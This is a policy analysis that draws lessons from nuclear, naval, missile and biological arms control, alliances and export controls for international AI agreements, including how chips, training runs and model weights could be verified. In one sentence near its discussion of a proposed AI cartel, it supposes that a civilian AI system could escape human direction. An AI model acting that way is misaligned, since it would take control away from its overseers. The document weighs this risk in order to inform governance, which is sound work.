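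Hidden intentions are harder to account for. CSIS distinguishes three groups of countries: those that never wanted the bomb, those that wanted it but joined under pressure, and those whose later leaders regretted joining. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, but every government has reason to claim that it belongs to the first. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference between members and nonmembers would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Minor omissions are therefore unlikely to reverse it, but a government's desire for nuclear weapons might, because it could easily have a large effect on both whether the government joins and whether it builds them.

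Comparing members with nonmembers also can't measure all of the treaty's effects. Kaplow (2014) argues that a regime's track record affects compliance more when a state's benefits depend on whether others comply. A country that stays out of the treaty but sees its neighbours accept inspections may feel safe enough to do without a bomb. The treaty has then helped, but the comparison makes it look less effective because a nonmember has also gone without a bomb. The true effect could be larger than Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate for this reason, or smaller because of hidden intentions.

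CSIS considers their estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks it may be impossible to settle the question with statistics. On a cautious reading, the treaty probably restrained some governments, but nobody knows how many.

The result is more encouraging for agreements that include rivals than for those among allies, because the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the treaty and nearly every other country eventually joined. The treaty also combined restraint with inspections and access to technology, much as Stafford and Trager propose for AI. The result is weaker evidence for a declaration without inspections or benefits for joining.

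Even in this system, states have punished violators unevenly. In the *Enforcement* chapter of his book, Kaplow finds that violators are less likely to face costly penalties if they belong to more of the non-proliferation regime's agreements. Other states seem to infer a violator's intentions from its memberships and use them to judge whether punishment is worthwhile. An AI coalition might also be lenient with well-connected members, which would weaken its safety rules in the countries with its most capable developers.

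### Whether peaceful nuclear trade spreads weapons

Governments often sell civilian technology to make money or improve relations with other countries. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether such deals help buyers get nuclear weapons, using data he assembled on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

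Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) for countries that received IAEA technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from preparing uranium to dealing with spent fuel. The IAEA, which inspects for weapons programmes, may therefore have helped some of them. This raises doubts about Stafford and Trager's plan to trade AI technology for restraint, because the plan is modelled on the IAEA.

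These correlations also have a selection problem. A government already considering a bomb has more reason to seek nuclear training and equipment, so its interest in a bomb may have led to the trade deal. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains several responses to Fuhrmann's article. Matthew Kroenig, one of the respondents, has elsewhere linked proliferation to a narrower category of "sensitive" help, meaning bomb designs and the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. If only that category is dangerous, suppliers can safely continue other nuclear trade.

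*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. There are good reasons to expect this, since power stations give a country trained staff and a source of plutonium. They can also create a nuclear bureaucracy that lobbies for a bomb, and provide an excuse for buying suspicious equipment.

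The order of events doesn't fit this story well. Miller counts 28 countries that operated or started building power reactors between 1945 and 2009 but never pursued nuclear weapons. Seventeen countries did pursue them after 1954, and Argentina was the only one with a power reactor already running when its effort began. Scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. France, South Africa and three others started building power reactors after they began pursuing weapons.

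The annual rates depend on the definition of an energy programme. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes in 0.17% of country-years, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the figures are 0.51% with an energy programme and 0.20% without. (These rates are far below Fuhrmann and Lupu's, partly because theirs come from a matched sample and Miller counts only the start of a programme.)

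The higher figure of 0.51% is based on only about four new weapons programmes in 780 country-years. One of them was Iran's, and Iran had stopped building its reactor when it began to seek weapons. Without Iran, the link is no longer close to statistical significance.

Countries with power reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build. After controlling for these differences, Miller found that countries with reactors in operation or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, but the estimate was not statistically significant. In the same model, countries with a basic level of industrial capacity had 7.24 times the odds of countries without it. None of the nine versions of the analysis showed a clear effect of energy programmes, and seven pointed towards fewer weapons programmes.

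Power stations didn't clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme succeeded (44%), as did three of the eight without one (38%). But if North Korea, which briefly had a power reactor under construction, is counted in the first group, the rates become 50% and 29%. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. They count against a large effect but can't rule out a smaller one, and even a few more countries with nuclear weapons could be disastrous.

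### Why a customer might hold back

Miller offers two explanations for why power stations haven't led to more bombs, and both also apply to trade in AI.

A nuclear power programme makes a weapons effort harder to hide. It needs regular imports, which foreign spies can exploit, and its reactors and scientists are easy to watch. Most suppliers also insist on inspections. A country that wants a bomb may therefore do better with a small hidden plant. After Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without outsiders noticing. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable Iraqi weapons programme and wrongly assumed that Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb. Iraq was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 ended the effort.

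A nuclear power programme also gives a country more to lose. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports. A country caught building a bomb could lose its imported fuel and, with it, part of its electricity supply.

Governments had to create much of this restraint. From 1978, the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and the suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992. Some of the research Miller cites finds that competition among suppliers can start a "race to the bottom" in export standards. Trade is therefore more likely to restrain a customer if the sellers agree on conditions and don't undercut one another. This is a reason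 for AI suppliers to make such an agreement, provided its conditions cover safety as well as political loyalty.

Another difference is that Fuhrmann counted agreements while Miller counted reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. These countries might have gained trained scientists without acquiring an expensive power supply that foreigners could threaten. Both findings could be right if knowledge makes a weapon easier to build and dependence on suppliers gives a country more to lose by building one. Fuhrmann and Miller didn't design their studies to test this explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

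### Whether alliances calm or inflame

A country with a powerful protector has less need for weapons of its own. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, American pressure and formal or informal security guarantees helped end nuclear weapons efforts in Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States also arranged to hand some of its nuclear weapons in Europe to NATO allies in wartime, partly to keep those allies from building their own.

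A security guarantee was neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a country from pursuing nuclear weapons. Miller's 28 countries with reactors but no weapons effort include the US allies West Germany, Italy and Japan, but also Sweden and Finland, which were outside both Cold War alliances. Australia, France, South Korea and Taiwan were US allies too, yet they appear on his list of countries that pursued the bomb.

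These lists can't show how much guarantees helped. A protector may give its firmest promises to the allies it thinks most likely to build a bomb, which would make the promises look less effective than they are. Guarantees also tend to come with threats to withdraw them, so an ally that gives up its programme may be responding to either. The statistics on the NPT have the same problem, because some of the restraint that seems to come from the treaty may be due to US guarantees or threats.

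The nearest AI equivalent to a security guarantee is a promise of access to advanced models. Judging by the nuclear cases, such a promise could plausibly keep some allies from building their own, but others will probably want their own technology anyway.

Political scientists also disagree about whether alliances prevent wars or help cause them. The selection problem is especially severe here because states look for allies when they expect trouble. Suppose safe countries have a 1% chance of conflict each year and threatened ones have a 10% chance. The threatened countries all sign defence pacts, which cut their risk to 5%, and the safe ones sign none. The signatories will still be five times as likely as the other countries to have a conflict, even though the pacts halved their risk.

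Comparing the same country before and after it signs a pact may not reveal the pact's effect. If the country's risk rose from 4% to 10% just before it signed and the pact then cut the risk to 5%, a comparison with the original 4% would make the pact look slightly harmful, even though it halved the risk. A researcher has to estimate what the risk would have been without the pact.

An alliance's effect also depends on what its members promise. A promise to help an ally only if it is attacked gives rivals a reason not to attack, while a promise to join an attack the ally starts gives them a reason to arm or strike first. AI agreements can't be divided as clearly into defensive and offensive ones, because the same chips can be used for defence or attack.

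A defence pact could both prevent wars and speed up an arms race, because a rival that no longer dares to attack may build up its forces instead. Critics of allied AI agreements fear the arms race, so even firm proof that such pacts prevent wars would not settle the argument over AI. To test whether pacts speed up arms races, researchers would have to measure how quickly a rival develops its technology after a pact, and count wars separately.

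### How far the nuclear evidence carries over to AI

An estimate such as Fuhrmann and Lupu's can't be converted into an expected reduction in AI risk. The nuclear studies are about whether a government starts a weapons programme, which most never do. Private companies already develop most advanced AI and would keep doing so even if every government lost interest in it, so the corresponding question for AI is how fast and how carefully they continue.

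AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A spy who steals the design of a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can measure, whereas a thief who copies an AI model can run it on any suitable computers. Inspectors can't account for every copy of a model as they can for all of a country's nuclear material, although they could still count the chips needed to train the largest models.

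Dependence on suppliers also works differently. A power station needs regular deliveries of fuel, but chips keep working for years after a supplier stops selling them. A customer that rents computing power or uses a model over the internet depends on its supplier more as a power station does, because the supplier can cut it off at once. If Miller is right about dependence, a coalition would keep more influence by renting out AI than by selling chips. But the backlash that Rhodium Group describes after users lost access to Fable 5 suggests that this influence also pushes customers to build their own systems.

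The last two columns of the table are judgments based on these considerations.

| Finding | Size | Confidence | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT members are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons (Fuhrmann and Lupu) | 1.14% a year, against 6.65% for nonmembers | Moderate that the treaty helped, low for the exact figures | Moderate for limits on chips and data centres, low for limits on software |
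| Peaceful nuclear agreements make weapons programmes more likely (Fuhrmann) | Larger for countries under threat | Low to moderate, since buyers may already want a bomb | Fairly high for sharing knowledge, because useful and dangerous AI overlap |
| Nuclear power programmes have little effect on the pursuit of weapons (Miller) | 1.4 times the odds, not statistically significant | Moderate that the effect is not large | Low for chip sales, higher for access that a supplier can withdraw |
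| American guarantees and pressure helped end some weapons efforts (New Paradigms Forum) | Three cases, no estimate of the average effect | Moderate for those cases, low as a general rule | Moderate for governments, low for companies that build AI for profit |

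## Arms control between rivals: five cases

Historians know enough about five attempts at arms control between rivals to ask whether each one made the rivalry safer or only gave one side a better way to compete. Archives sometimes show what a government planned before it signed a treaty, which statistics rarely do.

### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning large new battle fleets. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted most new construction of battleships and battlecruisers for ten years. It also limited their total tonnage in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan, and about 1.7 each for France and Italy.

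The treaty had no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that the signatories didn't need any. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would hear of one long before it was finished. Britain's Admiralty accepted that a rival might get away with building a slightly oversized ship, but didn't think it could get away with a large excess.

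The limits did restrain battleships. Governments scrapped existing ships and abandoned others half built, so they did more than promise what they would have done anyway. According to Coe and Vaynman, this treaty and its successor, signed in London in 1930, suppressed competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

But the navies kept competing in other types of ship. The 1922 treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the navies built many of the maximum size. The three main powers did not cap their cruiser fleets until 1930. Navies also converted some unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, including Japan's *Akagi*, which led the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

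The negotiations were competitive too. American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic messages during the conference and learned that Tokyo would accept the lower ratio if pressed. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation. After their faction became dominant at home, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. This political change, rather than secret cheating, ended the treaty. For about a dozen years it had done what supporters of agreements between rivals hope for, though only for the ships it covered.

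### The atomic bomb, 1946

In 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, so it depended on Soviet cooperation.

Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on June 14 and told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

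Moscow wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. The Soviet plan required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb of its own. Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first, and they never agreed on an order. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

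*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) concludes that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support may be shallow and cynical. An American official could back the Baruch Plan out of real fear of an arms race, or because a Soviet refusal would preserve the American nuclear monopoly and leave Moscow with the blame.

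The US House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* says that the plan failed and the arms race followed. The failure didn't necessarily cause the race, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The plan never took effect, so nobody can say whether it would have worked. Its failure is still a warning for Amodei's entente, which, like the plan, asks the weaker side to accept the leader's superiority now in return for benefits later.

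### Missiles and missile defences, 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led to two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

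Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance with SALT I. Talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT I to the better satellites both sides had by the time of the agreement. Missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe write that both countries at first deployed missiles and space rockets in the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground, which happened to make verification easier. In the 1972 agreements, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the other needed to verify.

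The freeze limited launchers but not warheads. By then, engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States installed the three-warhead Minuteman III in 550 silos, which raised the number of warheads in them from 550 to 1,650 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s with larger missiles, some carrying up to ten warheads.

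Some historians think American officials intended this kind of outcome. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments have had in arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in negotiating the ABM Treaty. According to Coe and Vaynman, Maurer also argues that Washington favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. The launcher freeze fits this description. Moscow was adding launchers quickly and Washington had no plans to add any, so the United States gave up little by agreeing to the freeze.

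Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues more broadly in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American officials doubted the nuclear stalemate would last and used limits on numbers to shift the competition towards accuracy and other qualities in which American technology was ahead. If that was the plan, it partly backfired, because the larger Soviet missiles had room for more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American diplomacy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully.

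The more traditional view is that the 1972 agreements steadied the rivalry. If one side can shoot down 100 incoming warheads, the other needs 200 to be sure that 100 will arrive. A limit on defences therefore removes a reason to build more missiles. The ABM Treaty's limit lasted three decades, until the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the search for this kind of stability can't fully explain the talks. In Cameron's view, both governments also used arms control to prevent war by containing challenges to their joint dominance that might have brought them into conflict.

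Both sides of this debate may be right, because a government can seek an advantage through a treaty that also makes war less likely. Maurer finds a defensible argument that pursuing each of the three aims can reduce the chance of war. Proving that officials wanted to compete therefore doesn't show whether a treaty improved safety, and the same is true of AI agreements. The 1972 limit on defences plausibly reduced the danger. The launcher freeze is better evidence that states use agreements to redirect a race towards what they do best.

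### Medium-range missiles, 1987

In 1979, the NATO allies decided both to station new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer talks about the Soviet missiles already aimed at it. When the American missiles began to arrive in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

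Satellites couldn't verify this ban because the missiles were small and their mobile launchers could move at night. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections at any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories, where they might have learned about stealth technology and radar.

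American negotiators later solved this problem by asking to inspect less. They proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought it could not hide enough to matter. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

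This case is the best evidence of the five that an agreement between rivals can reduce a danger. Both sides gave up modern weapons, and each could watch the other do it. The case also gives some support to Amodei's idea that a united alliance can bring a rival to terms, since the Soviet Union gave up missiles in return for the removal of NATO's. But the deployment led first to the walkout. The agreement came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and set out to ease the rivalry, so it is hard to say how much the alliance's pressure contributed.

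The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large number of missiles in the banned range. An AI agreement between the United States and China could become similarly fragile if a third country caught up with them.

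### Biological weapons, 1972

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, states promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. The United States gave up little by signing, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed as well, then greatly expanded its programme. Within two years, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

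Dodge and Hochberg fear that a rival might sign an AI treaty intending to break it. The Biological Weapons Convention is a stronger precedent for this than the Treaty of Versailles, because Germany's violations were widely known, whereas the Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for almost two decades. During that time, the convention restrained the United States, which had already ended its own programme, but not the Soviet Union.

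The history also counts against a simple version of the security dilemma, since the United States had given up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union expanded its programme anyway. But Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly show that it had stopped. Verification would have helped the United States as well, because it could have removed one of the Soviet programme's justifications.

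### American and Russian limits in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits while they worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months ended in August with no new treaty.

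In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Putin and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). At the start of December, no negotiations on new limits were under way.

Trump wants China to be part of any new treaty. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Equal limits would let China build up to the level of the other two, while limits based on current numbers would require it to accept permanent inferiority, which Japan eventually rejected in the 1930s.

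### Why such agreements are rare

Coe and Vaynman ask why two states seldom agree to limit their weapons, when doing so could keep the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse them because inspectors see more than the weapons they come to count, and what they learn may help the other side attack. A deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes an easy target.

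In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while the other watches for signs of it. The decision depends on five quantities:

- *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period.
- *τ* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded.
- *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal, all of which can go to rewarding the state that might cheat.
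- *G* is what that state gains if it succeeds, compared with being caught and punished.
- *k* is the cost of trying.

A successful attempt becomes public at once, so the chance that cheating comes to light is *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*). Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, a deal can hold if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

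With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, if a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state needs at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the weapon is quicker to build and the chance of success rises to 20%, the chance of detection has to rise to about 63%.

Now suppose that spies and satellites detect 30% of attempts without any help. That is enough for the two states to limit the slower weapon without inspectors, as the naval powers did with battleships. The quicker weapon requires detecting more than half of all attempts. If inspections that thorough would also reveal enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile, no level of inspection would make a deal acceptable to both states.

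If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, and inspectors would never need to be certain of catching a violation. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that a treaty on superintelligence wouldn't need perfect verification, but only if inspections are safe for the country being inspected.

The interwar powers ran into this problem when they tried to limit aircraft and armies. Factories that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, so spies alone couldn't verify a limit. Inspectors could have, as they had in Germany after the war. But Britain refused to admit them because its stocks of war materials had fallen dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

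In Iraq, the same problem contributed to a war. Coe and Vaynman note that Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at the presidential palaces and at the agency that both protected Saddam and hid weapons programmes. Saddam had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow his regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China or the United States refused to open its AI laboratories to inspectors, it would be equally hard to tell why.

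The theory explains these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves and judged the danger of inspections mainly from what officials believed. Some earlier scholars considered domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents were hard to overcome because neither government would accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. That may often be true, but in the INF talks Soviet leaders changed their minds about the danger of inspections within a few years, and the change of leader probably mattered as much as the new sensor.

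The problem is worse when a technology also has civilian uses. In earlier research, which they summarise in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe compare weapon technologies from the past 150 years on two features. The first is whether an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which determines how much else inspectors will see.

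Battleships pass the first test because they are easy to tell apart from civilian ships. Nuclear technology fails it because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But states have been willing to admit nuclear inspectors because the work takes place at a small number of separate sites, where inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe say a technology that fails both tests is in the "dead zone" for arms control. Space technology entered it in the 1970s, as satellites became common in both military and civilian work. Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the proposed ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Biotechnology has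 the same problem, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

### Chips, training runs and model weights

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. They reject an "IAEA for AI" because checking an advanced model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Their argument is mostly about models and the weapons that use them, but an agreement could instead limit the chips developers need or the training runs that produce models. Chips and training runs do better on the two tests.

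**Chips.** An AI chip looks the same whether it is helping to design a medicine or a weapon, so chips seem to fail the first test. But a limit on the total computing power at any one site would apply to every use, so inspectors wouldn't have to know what the chips were for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and used spies to check compliance. Their economies would have lost the use of those vehicles. A cap on computing power would likewise hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and the loss would grow as more of the economy came to rely on AI.

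Large data centres are about as hard to hide as battleships were. Chips are small, so the main difficulty would be finding those that smugglers had diverted or a government had spread across many ordinary buildings. As for the second test, an inspector who only counts chips learns little about how a country's models work but learns where its computing power is. A government that feared an attack on its data centres might refuse even a simple count. Still, chips are the most promising of the three things to limit.

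**Training runs.** Developers train a model by running many chips together, often for weeks or months. Satellite images can show the building but not what the chips are doing. Electricity use may not identify a training run either, because a data centre that serves millions of customers may use just as much. Inspectors could read the code and the records of each run, but would then learn the methods that give a company its lead.

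Engineers could try to get round this with a device, modelled on the sensor at the missile factory, that reports only whether a training run exceeded the agreed size. The host country would have to be confident that the device wasn't spying, and the other country that the host hadn't tampered with it. The speed of training makes verification harder. A battleship took years to build, so spies had many chances to notice it. If a country could finish a banned run in two months, the detection rate would have to be much higher, as it was for the quicker weapon in the worked example. The agreed size would also have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

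A neutral organisation could do the checking and report only whether each country was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could work in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the organisation was impartial and that the other side hadn't infiltrated it. After what happened in Iraq, Beijing would have reason to suspect infiltration.

The United States would probably want inspections more than China would. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, and a free press reports on American AI companies. During the Cold War, the same imbalance led the United States to favour inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them.

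**Model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A government could hide copies on a few drives, where satellites would not detect them, and the same weights can serve a hospital or an army. An inspector who received the file would have the model itself, and even one who could only ask it questions might learn a good deal about its owner's abilities. Weights therefore fail both tests badly. They resemble the microbes covered by the Biological Weapons Convention, because a laboratory can hide a small sample and grow more later. A ban on possessing certain models would depend almost entirely on its signatories' good faith.

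Members of Vaynman and Volpe's proposed AI cartel would make their military AI easier to recognise by building it with special hardware, separate networks or a digital watermark. Companies might accept such rules to protect their sales. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it up to $600 million a year. The underground missile silos are also an encouraging precedent, because a decision about how to deploy a weapon made it easier to identify.

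However, a missile silo is hard to disguise, while a government that wanted to cheat could leave off the watermark. The mark would identify only the military systems that a country had declared. The proposal also does little about loss of control, because a civilian system could escape human direction as easily as a military one.

Vaynman and Volpe say their cartel would need any secret lead to be short-lived and too small to let a state eliminate a rival, and companies' private information to be safe. Many of the strongest supporters of an agreement on superintelligence expect superintelligence to give the first state that builds it such a decisive advantage. If they are right, the cartel would be likely to break down when it was most needed, and an agreement would have to rely on limits that others can check from outside, such as the number and size of data centres.

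## Technology agreements among allies and suppliers: four cases

An agreement among allies changes both how fast and carefully its members work and how outsiders respond. Four cases are old enough for historians to trace both effects. The wartime pact on the atomic bomb and the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc are the closest to today's AI blocs. The other two cases, the nuclear suppliers and the countries that protected the ozone layer, were groups of a different kind.

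### The Quebec Agreement, 1943

Britain initially led the United States in work on the atomic bomb. In July 1941, a committee of British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. The committee's reports went to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee locked them in a safe. In August, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why the Americans were ignoring them. On October 9, President Roosevelt approved a much larger American project.

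Roosevelt offered to coordinate the American and British atomic bomb projects, but Churchill took two months to reply. By late 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British and saw little reason to share, so they cut off most information. Britain stopped sending scientists, which slowed the American work. A separate British bomb would have needed about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel in wartime.

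Roosevelt and Churchill ended this quarrel in Quebec on August 19, 1943, by agreeing to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or giving them information about it.

Pooling research probably sped up the development of the bomb, but nobody knows by how much. British scientists worked on enriching uranium, and several led groups at the Los Alamos laboratory. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American project, later called British help "helpful but not vital". Britain's most valuable contribution may have been the 1941 reports, which it shared two years before the agreement. But even saving a few months could have mattered, because the first test came only three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

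The agreement had no provision for slowing the work if the danger passed. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, and in late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the British team, left, but the project continued at full speed. The Allies had learned that their lead was safe and didn't use it to proceed more cautiously, although the war with Japan gave both governments another reason to continue. The requirement for consent did limit the members, but on July 4, 1945, before anyone had tested the bomb, Britain agreed to its use against Japan.

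The attempt to keep the Soviet Union out failed almost immediately. A Soviet spy had already given Moscow one of the 1941 reports, and another sent it details of the Quebec Agreement 16 days after the signing. Klaus Fuchs, who went to Los Alamos with the British team, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. Fuchs would probably not have seen that design if Britain and the United States had worked separately, so pooling their work also helped the rival they had excluded.

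The pact is less likely to have provoked the Soviet programme. Stalin had a small project under way by early 1943 in response to reports that others were building a bomb, and he ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima. The United States would probably have built the bomb without the pact, only somewhat later. The secrecy may still have done harm. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the physicist Niels Bohr's proposal to tell Moscow about the bomb before using it, in the hope of agreeing on international control. Stalin never received that offer, and he might have refused it, as he later refused the Baruch Plan.

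The partnership broke down soon after the war. In August 1946, the McMahon Act barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any country. Congress passed it without knowing about a 1944 promise to continue the collaboration, because someone had misfiled the American copy among a naval aide's papers. The exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for Moscow, had also made sharing politically impossible. British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, which was tested in 1952.

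The American cut-off wasn't the only reason for that decision. British officials had told the Americans in 1943 that they wanted nuclear weapons after the war, and the ministers also feared losing Britain's standing as a great power. Cooperation resumed after Congress amended the law in 1958, the year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain had regained access to American secrets by developing its own nuclear weapons, and allies cut off from American AI models might conclude that they should build their own too.

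### CoCom, 1949–1994

In the Cold War, the United States and its allies also tried to deny technology to their rival. They did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), as Lind and Mastanduno (2025) describe in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. CoCom eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member would sell to the Soviet bloc, including computers, telecommunications equipment and advanced metalworking machines. CoCom had no treaty because some governments didn't want to draw attention to the embargo.

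The embargo cost members sales, and they disagreed about how much to give up. American limits were usually tighter than those of the allies, who gave more weight to trade, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. In 1957, Britain stopped applying the stricter rules that CoCom's members had imposed on trade with China. In 1982, the United States tried to use American law to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan withdrew the measures within months.

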